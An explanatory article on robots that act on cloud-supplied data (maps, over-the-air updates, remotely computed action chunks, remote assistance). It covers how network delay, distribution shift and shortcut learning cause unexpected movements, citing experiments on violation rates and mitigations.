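# Robots that act on data from the cloud: how drones, driverless cars and medical robots can behave unexpectedly, and how the risk is assessed

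## What does it mean for a robot to act on data from the cloud?

In cloud robotics, a robot gets some of its computing, data or learned behaviour from remote servers over a network. This lets a fairly small machine use large maps, large neural networks and the records of other robots. A change to a file in a data centre can therefore alter how a car brakes or where a mechanical arm swings. Driverless cars, drones and medical robots all use such data, but they differ in what they receive and how directly it affects their movement.

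### From a server to a motor

An early example comes from RoboEarth, a European project to build a shared online database for robots. *A World Wide Web for Robots* (Waibel, Beetz and colleagues, 2011) describes a robot that served a drink to a patient in a mock-up hospital room. The robot started with skills for moving, perceiving and mapping, but no information about the room, the objects in it or the task.

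One item in the database was the last known position of a bottle, which came from earlier trials. It reached the robot's motors like this:

1. Someone sent the robot the written command "ServeADrink". The robot's software contacted the database and downloaded the matching "action recipe", a list of steps for a task in a form that does not depend on any one robot's hardware. It also downloaded a map of the room, rough positions of objects, and models for recognising and handling the cupboard, the bed and the bottle.
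2. The software turned the recipe into a chain of states, each of which triggers one of the robot's skills.
3. At the step for moving to a grasping position, the software looked up where the bottle had last been and passed that location to the robot's own driving skill.
4. The driving skill converted the location into motion of this particular robot's base.
5. The robot's camera then found the bottle, and the downloaded model supplied a grasp point and a suitable grip force.

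The stored position only steered the search towards the most likely part of the room, and the camera still had to confirm that the bottle was there. But the robot's first movement depended on a record from another day. If a nurse had moved the bottle in the meantime, the robot would have set off towards the wrong place even though no part of it was broken. To allow for this, the project's designers stored a time with each sighting so that software could give older sightings less weight.

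### Sensing, deciding and moving

Every robot of this sort repeats a loop, described in *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that use learned models. Sensors measure the robot's body and surroundings. A model selects an action, a controller works out the commands for it, and actuators (mostly motors) carry them out. The movement changes the surroundings, the sensors register the change, and the loop starts again.

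The parts of the loop run at different speeds. In *LeVERB* (2025), a study of a walking humanoid robot, onboard software reads the joint and balance sensors 500 times a second, and the robot's processor computes new joint positions 50 times a second. A larger model, which interprets camera images and a typed instruction, runs about 10 times a second on a desktop computer outside the robot. In RoboEarth, more than a decade earlier, the robot similarly updated its onboard model of the surroundings tens of times a second but received corrections from the database at most about once a second.

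Engineers tend to keep the fast part of the control loop on the robot and move the slow part to a server. A humanoid that starts to tip has a fraction of a second to move its foot, whereas the choice of which cup to pick up can usually wait. Data from the cloud therefore usually sets a goal and seldom controls a motor directly. The onboard loop adjusts the motors many times a second to reach that goal, and it will do so just as precisely when the goal is wrong, unless another check stops it.

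### Four kinds of data that a robot may receive

**Stored data** is the oldest kind. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in robots with learned intelligence, lists high-definition maps among the things that a connected driverless car takes from the cloud. These maps record lanes, kerbs and signs in fine detail. Google's early robot car combined maps and street images from the network with its own sensor readings to fix its position to within centimetres, according to the Aspen Institute's *Robots with the Heads in the Clouds*. A drone's flight plan is also stored data. All such data describes the world as it was when somebody recorded it, or as somebody planned for it to be.

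**Over-the-air updates** deliver new software, maps or model weights (the numbers in a neural network that determine how it responds to an input) after the robot has gone into service. Feng and colleagues count update services among the standard cloud connections of a driverless car. After an update, the same car may behave differently on the same street, even if it is offline at the time. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. It runs entirely on the robot, so the robot can work offline even though all its behaviour can come from a file produced elsewhere.

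**Movements computed live on a remote server** make the robot much more dependent on the network. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) describes the first version of Google DeepMind's robot model, which has a large part in the cloud and a small part on the robot's own computer. The cloud part responds in under 160 milliseconds, and the full path from camera image to movement takes about 250 milliseconds. Each response contains an action chunk, a short sequence of movements that the robot plays back, so the motors still receive 50 commands a second. The American company Physical Intelligence runs no model code on the robot. One of its co-founders said in April 2026 that almost all of its robot evaluations, including making coffee and folding laundry, use a model in a distant data centre.

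A person can also control the robot remotely, in place of a server. According to the transport newsletter Changing Lanes, staff at two Chinese robotaxi operators, Baidu's Apollo Go and WeRide, drive the cars themselves from a distance when needed. This is much the same for the car as being controlled by a remote model, since its driving commands still come over the network.

In **remote assistance**, staff answer a robot's questions or advise it without steering it continuously. The best-documented case is Waymo, the American robotaxi company. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) compares the service to phoning a friend. The car's software sends a request when it meets an ambiguous situation, and a person looks at the scene and replies. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) adds that the software can use the reply or reject it. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US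 robotaxi operations* reports that a reply takes seconds on average. The car keeps making its own driving decisions in the meantime.

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 such staff on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Nobody can steer dozens of cars at once, so the ratio is decent evidence for the company's claim that it does not drive the cars remotely, though not that the staff give good advice. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, the engineer and safety specialist Koopman (2026) thinks the question should be whether the car and the assistant together are acceptably safe, not who is in control. His framing seems more useful, since the network already changes the behaviour of a car that waits for a reply, whoever has formal control of it.

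The table shows roughly how drones, driverless cars and medical robots use each kind of data.

| What arrives | Drones | Driverless cars | Medical robots |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stored data | Flight plans, no-fly zones | Detailed road maps | Scans and surgical plans; floor maps for hospital delivery robots |
| Over-the-air updates | Flight software | Driving software and model weights | Software, usually under tighter control by the manufacturer or hospital |
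| Movements computed live | Uncommon; a remote pilot's commands take the same route | Uncommon; remote driving at some operators | Uncommon; a distant surgeon's hand movements in telesurgery |
| Remote assistance | A supervisor who reroutes or recalls an aircraft | Staff who reply to a car's request | Support staff who help a stuck delivery robot |

Remote models that compute movements in real time have so far mostly controlled robot arms and humanoids that handle objects. They are relevant here because their developers present them as general-purpose, and because the robots they control depend entirely on a server.

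### What "self-learning" means in practice

Companies and journalists often call robots "self-learning", and the word covers several different things. A little notation helps. Engineers use the word "policy" for the function that turns what a robot observes into what it does. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) writes it as

$$\pi_\theta(A_t \mid o_t, g)$$

Here $o_t$ is what the robot observes at time $t$, $g$ is its instruction, $A_t$ is the action chunk the model outputs, and $\theta$ is the model's weights. A robot may act differently from one minute to the next simply because $o_t$ has changed, for example because a person has walked in. This is reaction rather than learning, which in the strict sense means a change to $\theta$.

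There is also a case in between. Gao and colleagues point out that a robot can store records or skills in memory and use them later without any change to its weights. A cleaning robot that stores the sofa's position will take a different path the next day, and its owner may well say that it has learned.

In most products on sale, $\theta$ stays fixed while the robot works. The "self-learning" that sellers describe is usually fleet learning. Each robot records what it saw, what it did and how it turned out. The company gathers these records from the whole fleet, trains a model on them centrally, and sends the result back to every robot as a numbered version. Gao and colleagues treat releasing new weights and switching robots over to them as separate steps, and say the weights need validation before release.

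In 2026, Physical Intelligence added data from the laundry-folding robots of a partner company, Weave, to the central training of its model. Compared with the same model without that data, missed grasps fell by 42%, and a person had to step in half as often during a full load of laundry. The companies measured their own product, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but an improvement is plausible because data from real customers' laundry contains the awkward garments that laboratory data lacks.

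Some research systems learn from their robots' data much faster. In *SOP* (2026), each robot runs the latest policy and uploads its attempts, along with any human corrections. A learner in the cloud trains continuously on this data and sends new weights back while the robots are still working. *Learning while Deploying* (2026) reports a similar method on 16 two-armed robots and eight tasks, including restocking groceries. A single policy improved as the fleet gained experience and reached an average success rate of 95%. That is impressive for tasks like restocking, but about one attempt in twenty still failed, a rate that would be unacceptable for a car at a junction.

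By October 2026 *Learning from Fleet Experience* had extended the idea to 96 robots, with no human demonstrations or corrections after the start. The policy improves from the robots' own attempts and a record of how each one turned out. Robots on the same task may run different versions of the policy at the same moment, which makes accidents harder to explain. An engineer can load a fixed release and try to reproduce what the robot did, but if weights are streamed, the engineer first has to establish which ones were running at the time. People have also had little time to test any of the streamed weights.

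No one seems to have published a count of how common each arrangement is in 2026, so this is a judgment. Driverless cars, drones and medical robots in service normally run fixed versions, many of them based on fleet data. Continuous retraining across a fleet works, but it is used mainly on research fleets that handle objects, and even there the training happens on a central server. The rarest arrangement is probably the one that "self-learning" tends to suggest, in which a robot rewrites its own weights on board, alone, while serving the public.

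### From recipes to learned models

James Kuffner, then a researcher at Google, coined the term "cloud robotics" in 2010, when the RoboEarth project was already under way. In RoboEarth's final demonstration, in January 2014, four robots shared the system in a mock hospital room in Eindhoven (Payne, 2014, *RoboEarth tested in life-like scenario*). The project's central idea was to separate what to do from how a given machine does it. *A new world wide web strictly for robots*, an interview from CORDIS, the European Union's research information service, explains that the database held general recipes and that an interface on each robot translated them into that robot's own basic movements.

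People first wrote those recipes by hand, with a special editor. *RecipeMasterLLM* (2025) uses a language model to generate them instead. The more important change was to drop recipes in favor of vision-language-action models, which contain no list of steps written by a person. Physical Intelligence built an early one, π0, by starting from a model of three billion weights that had already learned from images and text on the web, and then training it on data from many different robots.

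Later models need little extra work to control a different robot body. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's on-device model adapts to a new two-armed robot with a few hours of data, typically fewer than 200 examples. The company announced the next version, Gemini Robotics 2.5, on 10 November 2026, and *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents it as the company's most capable model of this type.

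RoboEarth stored its recipes in a form that people could read, so an engineer could in principle open "ServeADrink" and see that the robot would drive to the bottle before it opened its gripper. Nobody can read a model's weights that way, so engineers learn what the model will do mostly by running it, which they can do in only a limited number of situations.

### Early forecasts, and a definition

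Waibel and colleagues, who worked on RoboEarth, warned that sharing data between robots would probably worsen existing safety problems and create "new and unexpected risks", though they thought the technical obstacles were far larger at the time.

The reinsurer Swiss Re also considered robots in the first edition of SONAR, its list of emerging risks, published in June 2013 (Swiss Re, 2013). One of the 27 topics, "The robots among us", covered autonomous machines, some of them capable of self-learning, that would clean houses, teach children and carry out surgery. It was the only topic that Swiss Re rated as both low in impact and more than ten years away. Driverless cars and pilotless aircraft had a separate entry, rated medium in impact and also more than ten years away.

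SONAR's low impact rating did not amount to a finding that robots were safe, because "impact" meant financial, reputational and regulatory consequences for the insurance industry. The timing has held up reasonably well for driverless cars, since Waymo was providing over 400,000 rides a week by early 2026, nearly thirteen years later. Drones arrived much faster than some people expected. Swiss Re's *New risks from drone technology* cites an early American forecast of 7,500 small unmanned aircraft within five years, and compares this with about 1.76 million recreational and 361,000 commercial registrations by 2023. The forecast and the registrations do not count quite the same thing, but the gap is too wide for that to matter. The CRO Forum's *Autonomous Machines* (2017), a joint paper from large insurers, already described such machines as an increasingly important part of present life.

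In the European Parliament briefing *What if I had to put my safety in the hands of a robot?*, Van Woensel and McCormack (2016) discussed the safety of all three kinds of robot. Their examples were a driver who died when his Tesla's autopilot failed to recognise another vehicle against a bright sky, drones that endanger aircraft, and medical devices that an attacker could alter to give a fatal dose. They also wrote that most fatal accidents with network-connected robots in factories happen during maintenance, when the robot moves in a way the worker did not expect. They gave no figures for this, but the example is helpful because the robot may have been doing exactly what it was programmed to do.

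From here on, unexpected behaviour means movement or inaction that designers, operators or bystanders, or any one of these groups, did not foresee. The maintenance accident therefore counts even if the robot's designers could have predicted the movement precisely.

A robot's behaviour does not count as unexpected just because it is new. According to its CORDIS record, the RoboEarth project aimed for robots to carry out useful tasks in circumstances that nobody had planned for at design time. A robot that picks up an unfamiliar bottle and serves the drink has done what the project intended.

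The definition includes inaction because stopping can be dangerous. Designers often make stopping the fallback state, the condition a robot enters when it cannot continue safely. This is nearly always harmless for an arm at a workbench, but a car that loses contact with its remote assistants could stop on a railway crossing. Even if the car stopped as its designers intended, the behaviour is unexpected because the people in the car and the train driver did not foresee it.

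## What happens when instructions from the cloud arrive late?

A complete loss of contact, as with the car on the railway crossing, is an extreme case. Most delays last a fraction of a second, and the robot keeps moving during them. An instruction that arrives late can be wrong even if nothing has broken down, because the model computed it for surroundings that have since changed.

A robot that keeps moving while an instruction is delayed travels a distance equal to its speed multiplied by the delay. In 200 milliseconds, a car at 30 miles per hour (13.4 metres per second) travels 2.7 metres, and a surgical tool moving at 50 millimetres per second travels 10 millimetres. Neither figure includes the distance covered while braking or changing direction. The car figure applies mainly to cars under remote control, and a surgeon who notices the lag can slow down. Delay also matters for a stationary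 robot, because a person walking towards it at 1.4 metres per second gets 28 centimetres closer in the same time.

### Where the delay comes from

To get a movement instruction from a server, a robot uploads its camera images, the request waits in a queue, the model computes the instruction, and the server sends it back.

On a good connection, the network adds little delay. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026), which estimates delays for vision-language-action models mathematically, assumes about 3 milliseconds for recent Wi-Fi, 10 for 5G and 25 for 4G, plus 10 to 100 if the server is in a cloud data centre. On a bad connection, congestion or a switch between masts can delay data by hundreds of milliseconds to several seconds, as Nguyen, Jin and colleagues note in *Speculative Policy Orchestration* (2026).

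The model often takes longer to compute a response than the network takes to carry the data. In *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, Black, Galliker and Levine (2025) tested a two-armed robot controlled by π0.5, the successor to Physical Intelligence's π0 model. The model needed 76 milliseconds per response, and the local network added 10 to 20 milliseconds.

Queueing is the least predictable part of the delay because it depends on what other robots are doing. The X Square Robot Team (2026), in *Scaling VLA Serving Under Robotic Execution Constraints*, measured this delay for a company with hundreds of robots at work. When eight robots shared one graphics processor, the type of chip that runs most neural networks, the median response took 20 milliseconds. With 16 robots it took 306 milliseconds, and with 32 it took 581. The team's scheduling software cut the last two figures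 to 39 and 235. In *Serving Agentic Robot Fleets* (2026), one processor could serve 32 robots if each could wait a full second for its next chunk of instructions, but only one robot if the limit was a quarter of a second. A robot may therefore respond late because someone has switched on other robots in another building, and nobody watching the late robot would see the cause.

The X Square team also measured how delay affects real work. It added up to 200 milliseconds to the normal response time of about 50 milliseconds for a robot that pushes parcels onto a conveyor belt. An extra 50 milliseconds made no noticeable difference, but an extra 200 cut the robot's output by 29.6%, from 1,920 completed parcels an hour to 1,352. Most of the loss appeared once the added delay passed 100 milliseconds. The team tested one robot in three five-minute trials per setting, but the drop was several times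 larger than the variation between trials. In a separate test, adding 350 milliseconds raised the average number of attempts the robot needed to flip a parcel over from 1.05 to 1.75. The team measured lost work rather than danger, though each extra attempt is another chance to damage something.

### How action chunks hide delay

If a robot had to ask the server for each movement separately, it would stop after every one. Action chunks avoid this. With settings like those of Black and colleagues, the process goes as follows:

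1. The robot sends its latest camera images and joint positions to the server.
2. The model returns a chunk of 50 movements, one for every 20 milliseconds, which is enough for one second.
3. The robot starts to play the chunk back. It will normally use only about the first 25 movements, since the later ones rest on older information.
4. Before those 25 run out, the robot sends new images and continues with the old chunk while the server computes.
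5. When the new chunk arrives, its first few movements belong to moments that have already passed. The robot skips them, about six in this set-up, and joins the new chunk partway through.

The delay is still there, but the motors never run out of commands.

While the robot plays back a chunk, its onboard controller still reads the joint sensors and corrects the motors, but the camera no longer influences which movement comes next. If someone moves a cup just after step 1, the arm keeps reaching for the place where the cup was. Engineers call this open-loop control, meaning control without feedback. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a robot which keeps playing a chunk through an unexpected collision can build up dangerous force. A longer chunk covers a longer delay but also lengthens the time without feedback. Switching often between short chunks tends to make the motion jerky.

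Switching to a new chunk can itself cause problems. In an example from Black and colleagues, the old chunk takes the arm above an obstacle and the new one takes it below. Switching suddenly jerks the arm, and averaging the two paths may send it straight into the obstacle. When the researchers added 100 or 200 milliseconds of delay on the real robot, the averaging methods made the arms shake so badly that the protective stop triggered. A robot that paused for each new chunk stayed stable but slowed down in proportion to the delay.

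Their own method, real-time chunking, holds fixed the movements that the robot will have made by the time the new chunk arrives, and makes the model generate the rest to fit. It lost no performance even with the extra 200 milliseconds, on six tasks that included folding shirts and lighting a candle with a match. That is a strong result for smoothness, but shirts and candles mostly stay where they are, and fixing more movements in advance delays the robot's response to new information. *VLASH* (2025) instead improves on the plain method by having the model plan from the position that the arm will have reached when the new chunk starts. That position is predictable because the movements in between are already fixed, but the position of a passer-by's hand can't be predicted this way.

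### Action age

The network delay alone understates how old a robot's information is. Liu and Thapa Magar (2026), in *When Delay Meets Drift*, use a better measure, the action age. It is the time between the observation behind a movement and the moment the robot carries that movement out:

$$A = t_{\text{exec}} - t_{\text{obs}}$$

When movements come in chunks, a movement's action age is the delay plus the time from the start of the chunk to that movement. In the paper's set-up, each movement lasts 50 milliseconds and the robot switches to a new chunk after ten of them. The action age therefore runs from 0 to 450 milliseconds even with no delay, and from 400 to 850 milliseconds with a delay of 400.

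### Delay combined with a shifted camera

Liu and Thapa Magar tested whether delay makes a robot more dangerous, and whether this depends on what else is wrong. They used a version of π0.5 further trained on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for robot arms. In each of their ten tasks, the arm has to pick up a black bowl from a different starting place and put it on a plate.

They turned the main camera around the workspace by 0, 30, 45 or 60 degrees and left the arm's wrist camera unchanged. They combined each angle with a delay of 0, 50, 100, 200 or 400 milliseconds, which gives 20 combinations. Every combination ran the same 200 episodes (20 starting layouts for each task) with the same random numbers in the model, or 4,000 episodes in total, so no combination got harder layouts than another.

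An episode had a violation if the robot moved an object that was not part of the task by more than 2 centimetres, or pressed on such an object, a fixture or the table with more than 150 newtons of force, roughly the weight of 15 kilograms. The researchers set both limits before the main experiment. The results table shows the percentage of episodes with a violation.

| Camera shift | No delay | 50 ms | 100 ms | 200 ms | 400 ms |
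| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0° | 4.5 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| 30° | 7.5 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 17.5 |
| 45° | 6.0 | 8.5 | 10.5 | 13.5 | 35.5 |
| 60° | 21.5 | 23.0 | 28.5 | 37.5 | 58.5 |

Even the longest delay did little harm when the camera was in its usual place, and the arm still completed 91.5% of its tasks. With the camera turned by 60 degrees, the same delay raised violations from 21.5% to 58.5% and cut the success rate from 57.5% to 6%.

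To measure how much of this comes from the combination, Liu and Thapa Magar subtract the separate effects. If $R$ is the violation rate, the interaction is

$$I = R_{\text{both}} - R_{\text{shift only}} - R_{\text{delay only}} + R_{\text{neither}}$$

For 60 degrees and 400 milliseconds this gives

$$I = 0.585 - 0.215 - 0.080 + 0.045 = 0.335$$

The last term adds back the ordinary risk of 4.5%, which is part of both subtracted rates and would otherwise be subtracted twice. The camera shift alone adds 17 percentage points to this risk and the delay alone adds 3.5, so if the effects simply added up, 25% of episodes would contain a violation. The real figure was 33.5 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval of 25 to 43 points. The interaction was positive in all ten tasks, ranging from 5 to 70 points.

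The 45-degree row may be more worrying. The violation rate was 6% with the shift alone and 8% with the delay alone, both close to the ordinary 4.5%, but 35.5% with the two together. An engineer who tested one disturbance at a time would probably have passed both. Shorter delays can also be dangerous. At 60 degrees, a delay of 200 milliseconds already produced an interaction of 16.5 points, and that is less than the 221 milliseconds a consumer graphics card needs to compute one of this model's chunks.

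### Why two harmless disturbances can be harmful together

The likely explanation is that the two errors add up, and harm begins only when their sum exceeds the arm's safety margin. Suppose an arm normally passes a neighbouring bowl with 3 centimetres to spare. The shifted camera puts it 2 centimetres off course, and so does the delay. Either error alone leaves a gap of 1 centimetre, but together they push the arm into the bowl. One of the paired episodes went much like this. The arm completed its task safely with the delay alone and with the shifted camera alone. With both, it swept across the table, knocked a bowl that wasn't part of the task 19 centimetres and pressed on the table with 201 newtons.

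The same argument applies to violation rates. Suppose the camera shift uses up $u_E$ of the margin and the delay uses up $u_C$, and let $F(u)$ be the share of episodes whose margin is smaller than $u$. The violation rate is then $F(u_E + u_C)$. If most episodes have a comfortable margin and only a few have a small one, $F$ starts out nearly flat and gets steeper. A given delay then raises the violation rate more when the camera shift has already used up part of the margin.

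Liu and Thapa Magar did not measure the margins, so this remains a hypothesis that fits their results. They found that successive chunks differed more from each other as the camera turned, which suggests that turning the camera also makes the model's output less steady. But at any one camera angle, the episodes with the largest differences were not the ones that delay harmed most, so these differences would make a poor warning signal. Longer episodes could also explain part of the rise in violations, because an episode ended at success or after 14 seconds, which gave an arm that failed more time to hit something. They cannot explain all of it, because at 60 degrees the share of failed episodes with a violation also rose with delay, from 44% to 62%.

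The experiment covers one model and one family of tasks, all in simulation. The simulator pauses while the model computes, so the researchers imitated the delay by giving the robot chunks based on older observations. They kept each delay constant, whereas delays on real networks vary and connections sometimes stall, and they switched between chunks without a correction such as real-time chunking. The shifted camera is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in a model's training data and those in use, and more varied training might reduce its effect. The exact percentages will probably not carry over to other robots. The reason to test delay and other disturbances together seems much more likely to carry over, since it depends only on a robot having a limited margin that both delay and another disturbance reduce.

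### Predicting ahead and checking on the robot

Speculative Policy Orchestration, a method from Nguyen and colleagues, keeps the large model in the cloud but lets the robot detect when its instructions are out of date. The server predicts the next few movements and the state that the robot and the objects should be in after each one, and sends both to the robot. Before each movement, software on the robot compares the real state with the predicted one. If they are close enough, the robot makes the movement. Otherwise, it discards the remaining predictions, holds still and requests new ones.

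The number of predicted steps varies between two and ten. It grows by one while the predictions hold and shrinks in proportion to the error after a mismatch. Ten steps of 20 milliseconds last 200 milliseconds, enough to cover the tests' artificial delay of 150 milliseconds (give or take 30).

In simulation, a robot arm using the method with perfect predictions stacked blocks and fitted a square ring onto a peg in every trial, with 4.8 and 2.7 seconds of idle time respectively. An arm that waited for each reply stood idle for 10.7 seconds and reached the step limit before it finished either task. On the ring task with learned and less accurate models, the method cut idle time by over 60% compared with waiting, and discarded about 60% fewer predictions than a version that always fetched ten steps.

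The results were weaker on the hardest task, putting groceries in a cupboard. The arm stored six of the seven items but never completed the task, even with perfect predictions, and it spent slightly longer idle than the arm that waited (56.5 seconds against 53.6). On the two easier tasks, a fixed ten-step buffer was just as fast. The check is therefore useful mainly because it stops the robot when a prediction fails, and it needs the objects' positions to do that. A simulator supplies these exactly, but a real robot has to estimate them from its sensors.

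Holding still has drawbacks too. An instant stop would strain a real robot arm, so Nguyen and colleagues recommend a gradual one. A drone that loses its link in flight may not be able to hold still at all.

### Choosing where to ask

A robot driving around a building may have a good connection in one corridor and almost none in the next. If its current instruction runs out in the bad corridor, it stops there and may be unable to send the request that would get it moving again. *Communication-Aware Robot Execution for Cloud Inference under Spatially Heterogeneous Connectivity* (Liu, Ohsita and colleagues, 2026) treats the place from which the robot sends its next request as part of its route.

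In their simulation, the cloud gives a small wheeled robot one waypoint at a time, 5 to 6 metres ahead, and takes about 6 seconds to compute the next. The robot has a map of signal strength and estimates how long a request will take:

$$T_{\text{window}} = T_{\text{up}} + T_{\text{down}} + T_{\text{infer}} + \text{margin}$$

The terms are the upload time, the download time, the model's computing time and an allowance for variation in the computing time. The robot then looks for a spot that has enough signal for the upload and is close enough to another connected spot for the robot to get there in time to receive the reply. It may make a short detour to reach the upload spot, and it keeps driving while it waits for the reply.

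With the new method, the robot reached its goal in 94.5%, 100% and 100% of runs at waypoint spacings of 5, 5.5 and 6 metres, and on average under 1% of its requests failed. A robot that stopped to wait for each instruction reached its goal in 32.7% to 41.8% of runs. When the researchers removed only the choice of location from the new method, 14% to 19% of requests failed and the success rates fell to 65.5%, 78.2% and 90.9%, so the location clearly matters.

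Stopping to wait is a weak baseline for comparison, though. A robot that simply sent a request about every 10 seconds succeeded in 78.2%, 94.5% and 98.2% of runs. At the wider spacings, the main gain was fewer requests and less waiting. The simulation also used the same signal map for both the robot's planning and the network itself, so the map was always right. The researchers built it from real Wi-Fi measurements, but people and doors in a real building change the signal from hour to hour.

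### Running a model on the robot

Running the model on the robot removes the delays from network transfer and the shared queue, but computing often takes longer because a robot can carry only a limited computer. *VLA-ULAP* (Cao, Oi and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements of π0.5 without special optimisation. It took 76.4 milliseconds on a desktop graphics card rated at up to 450 watts, and 457.9 milliseconds on a computer made for robots and rated at up to 130 watts. The second time is longer than the worst delay in Liu and Thapa Magar's experiment.

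The extra computer also adds weight, heat and cost. It can shorten battery life by up to about 45%, according to earlier work cited by Adamopoulos, Fakhri and colleagues in *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026). They found that a nearby server was up to three times faster than onboard computing, even including the Wi-Fi transfer. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* similarly estimates that onboard computing is faster only when the robot depends on a 4G link or worse, or on a distant data centre.

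Choosing a smaller model does not reliably shorten the delay, because size is a poor guide to speed. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-HWBench*, ran 18 open models on the same robot computer and measured response times from 77 milliseconds to 6.3 seconds. The number of weights explained only 9% of the variation in response time. Two models with 3.1 and 3.8 billion weights differed in speed by a factor of 53, mainly because the slower one writes out its movements digit by digit. Only 10 of the 19 configurations produced movements as fast as the simulated robot used them. Optimisation helps a lot where it is available, and it made π0.5 about seven times faster.

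A robot can also alternate between a large remote model and a small onboard one. Cao and colleagues tested this with an onboard model of about 7.4 million weights, roughly 1/400 the size of one of the large models they used. It responds in 21 milliseconds on a small, low-power computer. Across four simulated test sets, the combination cut remote calls by 45% to 77% and kept 95% to 98.5% of the original success rate. On two tasks with changing scenes, it succeeded more often than the large model π0.5 alone, by 11 and 15.5 percentage points, because it could respond sooner.

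In trials with a real arm, which put a ball in a bowl and a glue stick in a cup, the robot made about 70% fewer remote calls with no visible loss of success. Those tasks are easy, however, and the onboard model ran on a Mac, not on the small computer used to measure the 21-millisecond figure. The tiny model also needs its own training examples and lacks some of the large model's breadth. Cao and colleagues switch between the two models on a fixed schedule because switching according to the situation brought no consistent improvement. The small model may therefore be in control at a difficult moment, when the large one would be most useful.

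## Why does learned behaviour fail in conditions its data did not cover?

In Liu and Thapa Magar's experiment, turning the camera by 60 degrees caused many more violations even without a delay, although nothing on the table had changed. The pictures no longer looked like those in the model's training data. This mismatch, called distribution shift, can affect any robot with learned behaviour.

Most robot models learn from demonstrations, which are recordings of a person steering the robot through a task. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ until the model's movements come as close as possible, on average, to the recorded ones:

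$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(o,a)\sim D}\big[\mathcal{L}(\pi_\theta(o),\, a)\big]$$

Here $D$ is the collection of recordings, $o$ is what the robot observed, $a$ is the movement the person made, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the gap between that movement and the model's. The average covers only situations in $D$. If $D$ contains no picture from a tilted camera, two sets of weights can do equally well in training but move the arm very differently once the camera tilts, and the formula contains no term that favours the safer set.

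The model turns any image into a short sequence of actions, however unfamiliar the image is. Some models also output a confidence score, which often drops when fog or noise degrades the image. But Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026) point out in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* that high confidence does not guarantee that a driving model has interpreted the scene correctly.

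### Learning from the wrong cue

A model can fit its training data perfectly by relying on something that has nothing to do with the task. Xing, Luo and colleagues showed this with a real robot arm in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025). They trained the robot-control model π0 further on two sets of demonstrations, each with its own camera position and its own instruction. When they then combined the first camera position with the second instruction, the arm carried out the first instruction. In training, the camera position had predicted the right movement just as well as the instruction had.

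The researchers measure how much the camera position reveals about the task on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). For two equally large sets that have no camera positions and no tasks in common, the value is

$$\bar{I} = \frac{4}{C + 4}$$

where $C$ is the variety within the sets, in bits, added up over the camera positions and tasks of both. With one camera position and one task per set, $C$ is 0 and the camera position gives the task away completely. With four equally common positions and four equally common tasks per set, $C$ is 8 and the value falls to a third.

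Variety helps only if the camera positions and the tasks vary independently. When Xing and colleagues increased the number of camera positions from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own position, a smaller model's success on new combinations dropped to zero. On the real arm, adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both positions, raised success on unfamiliar combinations from 20% to 75%, and the arm stopped relying on the camera position.

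Larger collections have the same weakness. Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of more than a million robot recordings, consists of many smaller sets from different laboratories, each with its own rooms and camera angles. Xing and colleagues asked three models trained on it to put a spoon on a towel in a simulated scene. Nobody had tampered with the data, but all three went to pick up a Coke can, a task from a different part of the collection.

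### How far success falls

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten openly available models, including π0 and several variants of OpenVLA. They ran each model on the simulated LIBERO tasks and applied one disturbance at a time. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

| Disturbance | What changed | Average of ten models | Worst model | Best model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
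| None | – | 90.6 | 76.5 | 97.6 |
| Camera | Distance, position or angle | 28.5 | 0.3 | 66.4 |
| Starting pose | Joint angles of the arm at the start | 30.5 | 4.1 | 50.3 |
| Sensor noise | Blur and similar image faults | 50.8 | 12.2 | 79.4 |
| Layout | Extra objects, or the target moved | 60.9 | 31.6 | 77.1 |
| Light | Brightness, direction, colour, shadows | 61.0 | 4.4 | 91.6 |
| Instruction | Same task in other words | 65.3 | 26.8 | 83.6 |
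| Background | Texture of walls and surfaces | 67.5 | 14.5 | 92.5 |

π0 fell from 94.2% to 15.8% with a changed camera and to 6.6% with a different starting pose. A second camera on the arm's wrist, which moves with the gripper, helped considerably. One OpenVLA variant with a wrist camera completed 59.7% of tasks after the main camera changed, against 16.8% for a version without it.

The fairly good results for reworded instructions are misleading. When Fei and colleagues deleted the instruction, one OpenVLA variant did about as well as before on one of the four groups of tasks. When they asked for tomato sauce in a scene where the training task was to pick up alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero because the arm tended to go for the soup. Extra objects on the table barely affected about half of the models, but moving the target greatly reduced performance. These models had apparently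 learned where the object usually stands more than what it looks like.

Newer models do much better. Across all 10,030 disturbed tasks, the best of the original models completed 69.6%. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 80% for a newer model with no training on the disturbances. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% for its own model, after training on the official demonstrations, and 85.7% for π0.5. With a changed starting pose, the *ΔWAM* model completed 96.2%, while no original model completed more than 50.3%. The *ΔWAM* method alone does not solve the problem of a changed camera.

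More varied training data can solve much of that problem. Fei and colleagues trained an OpenVLA variant on over 20,000 extra simulated recordings, and its success rate with a changed camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. But the recordings came from the same software that generated the tests, so the model had trained on the kinds of change it was tested on. With a changed starting pose, it still succeeded only 30.3% of the time.

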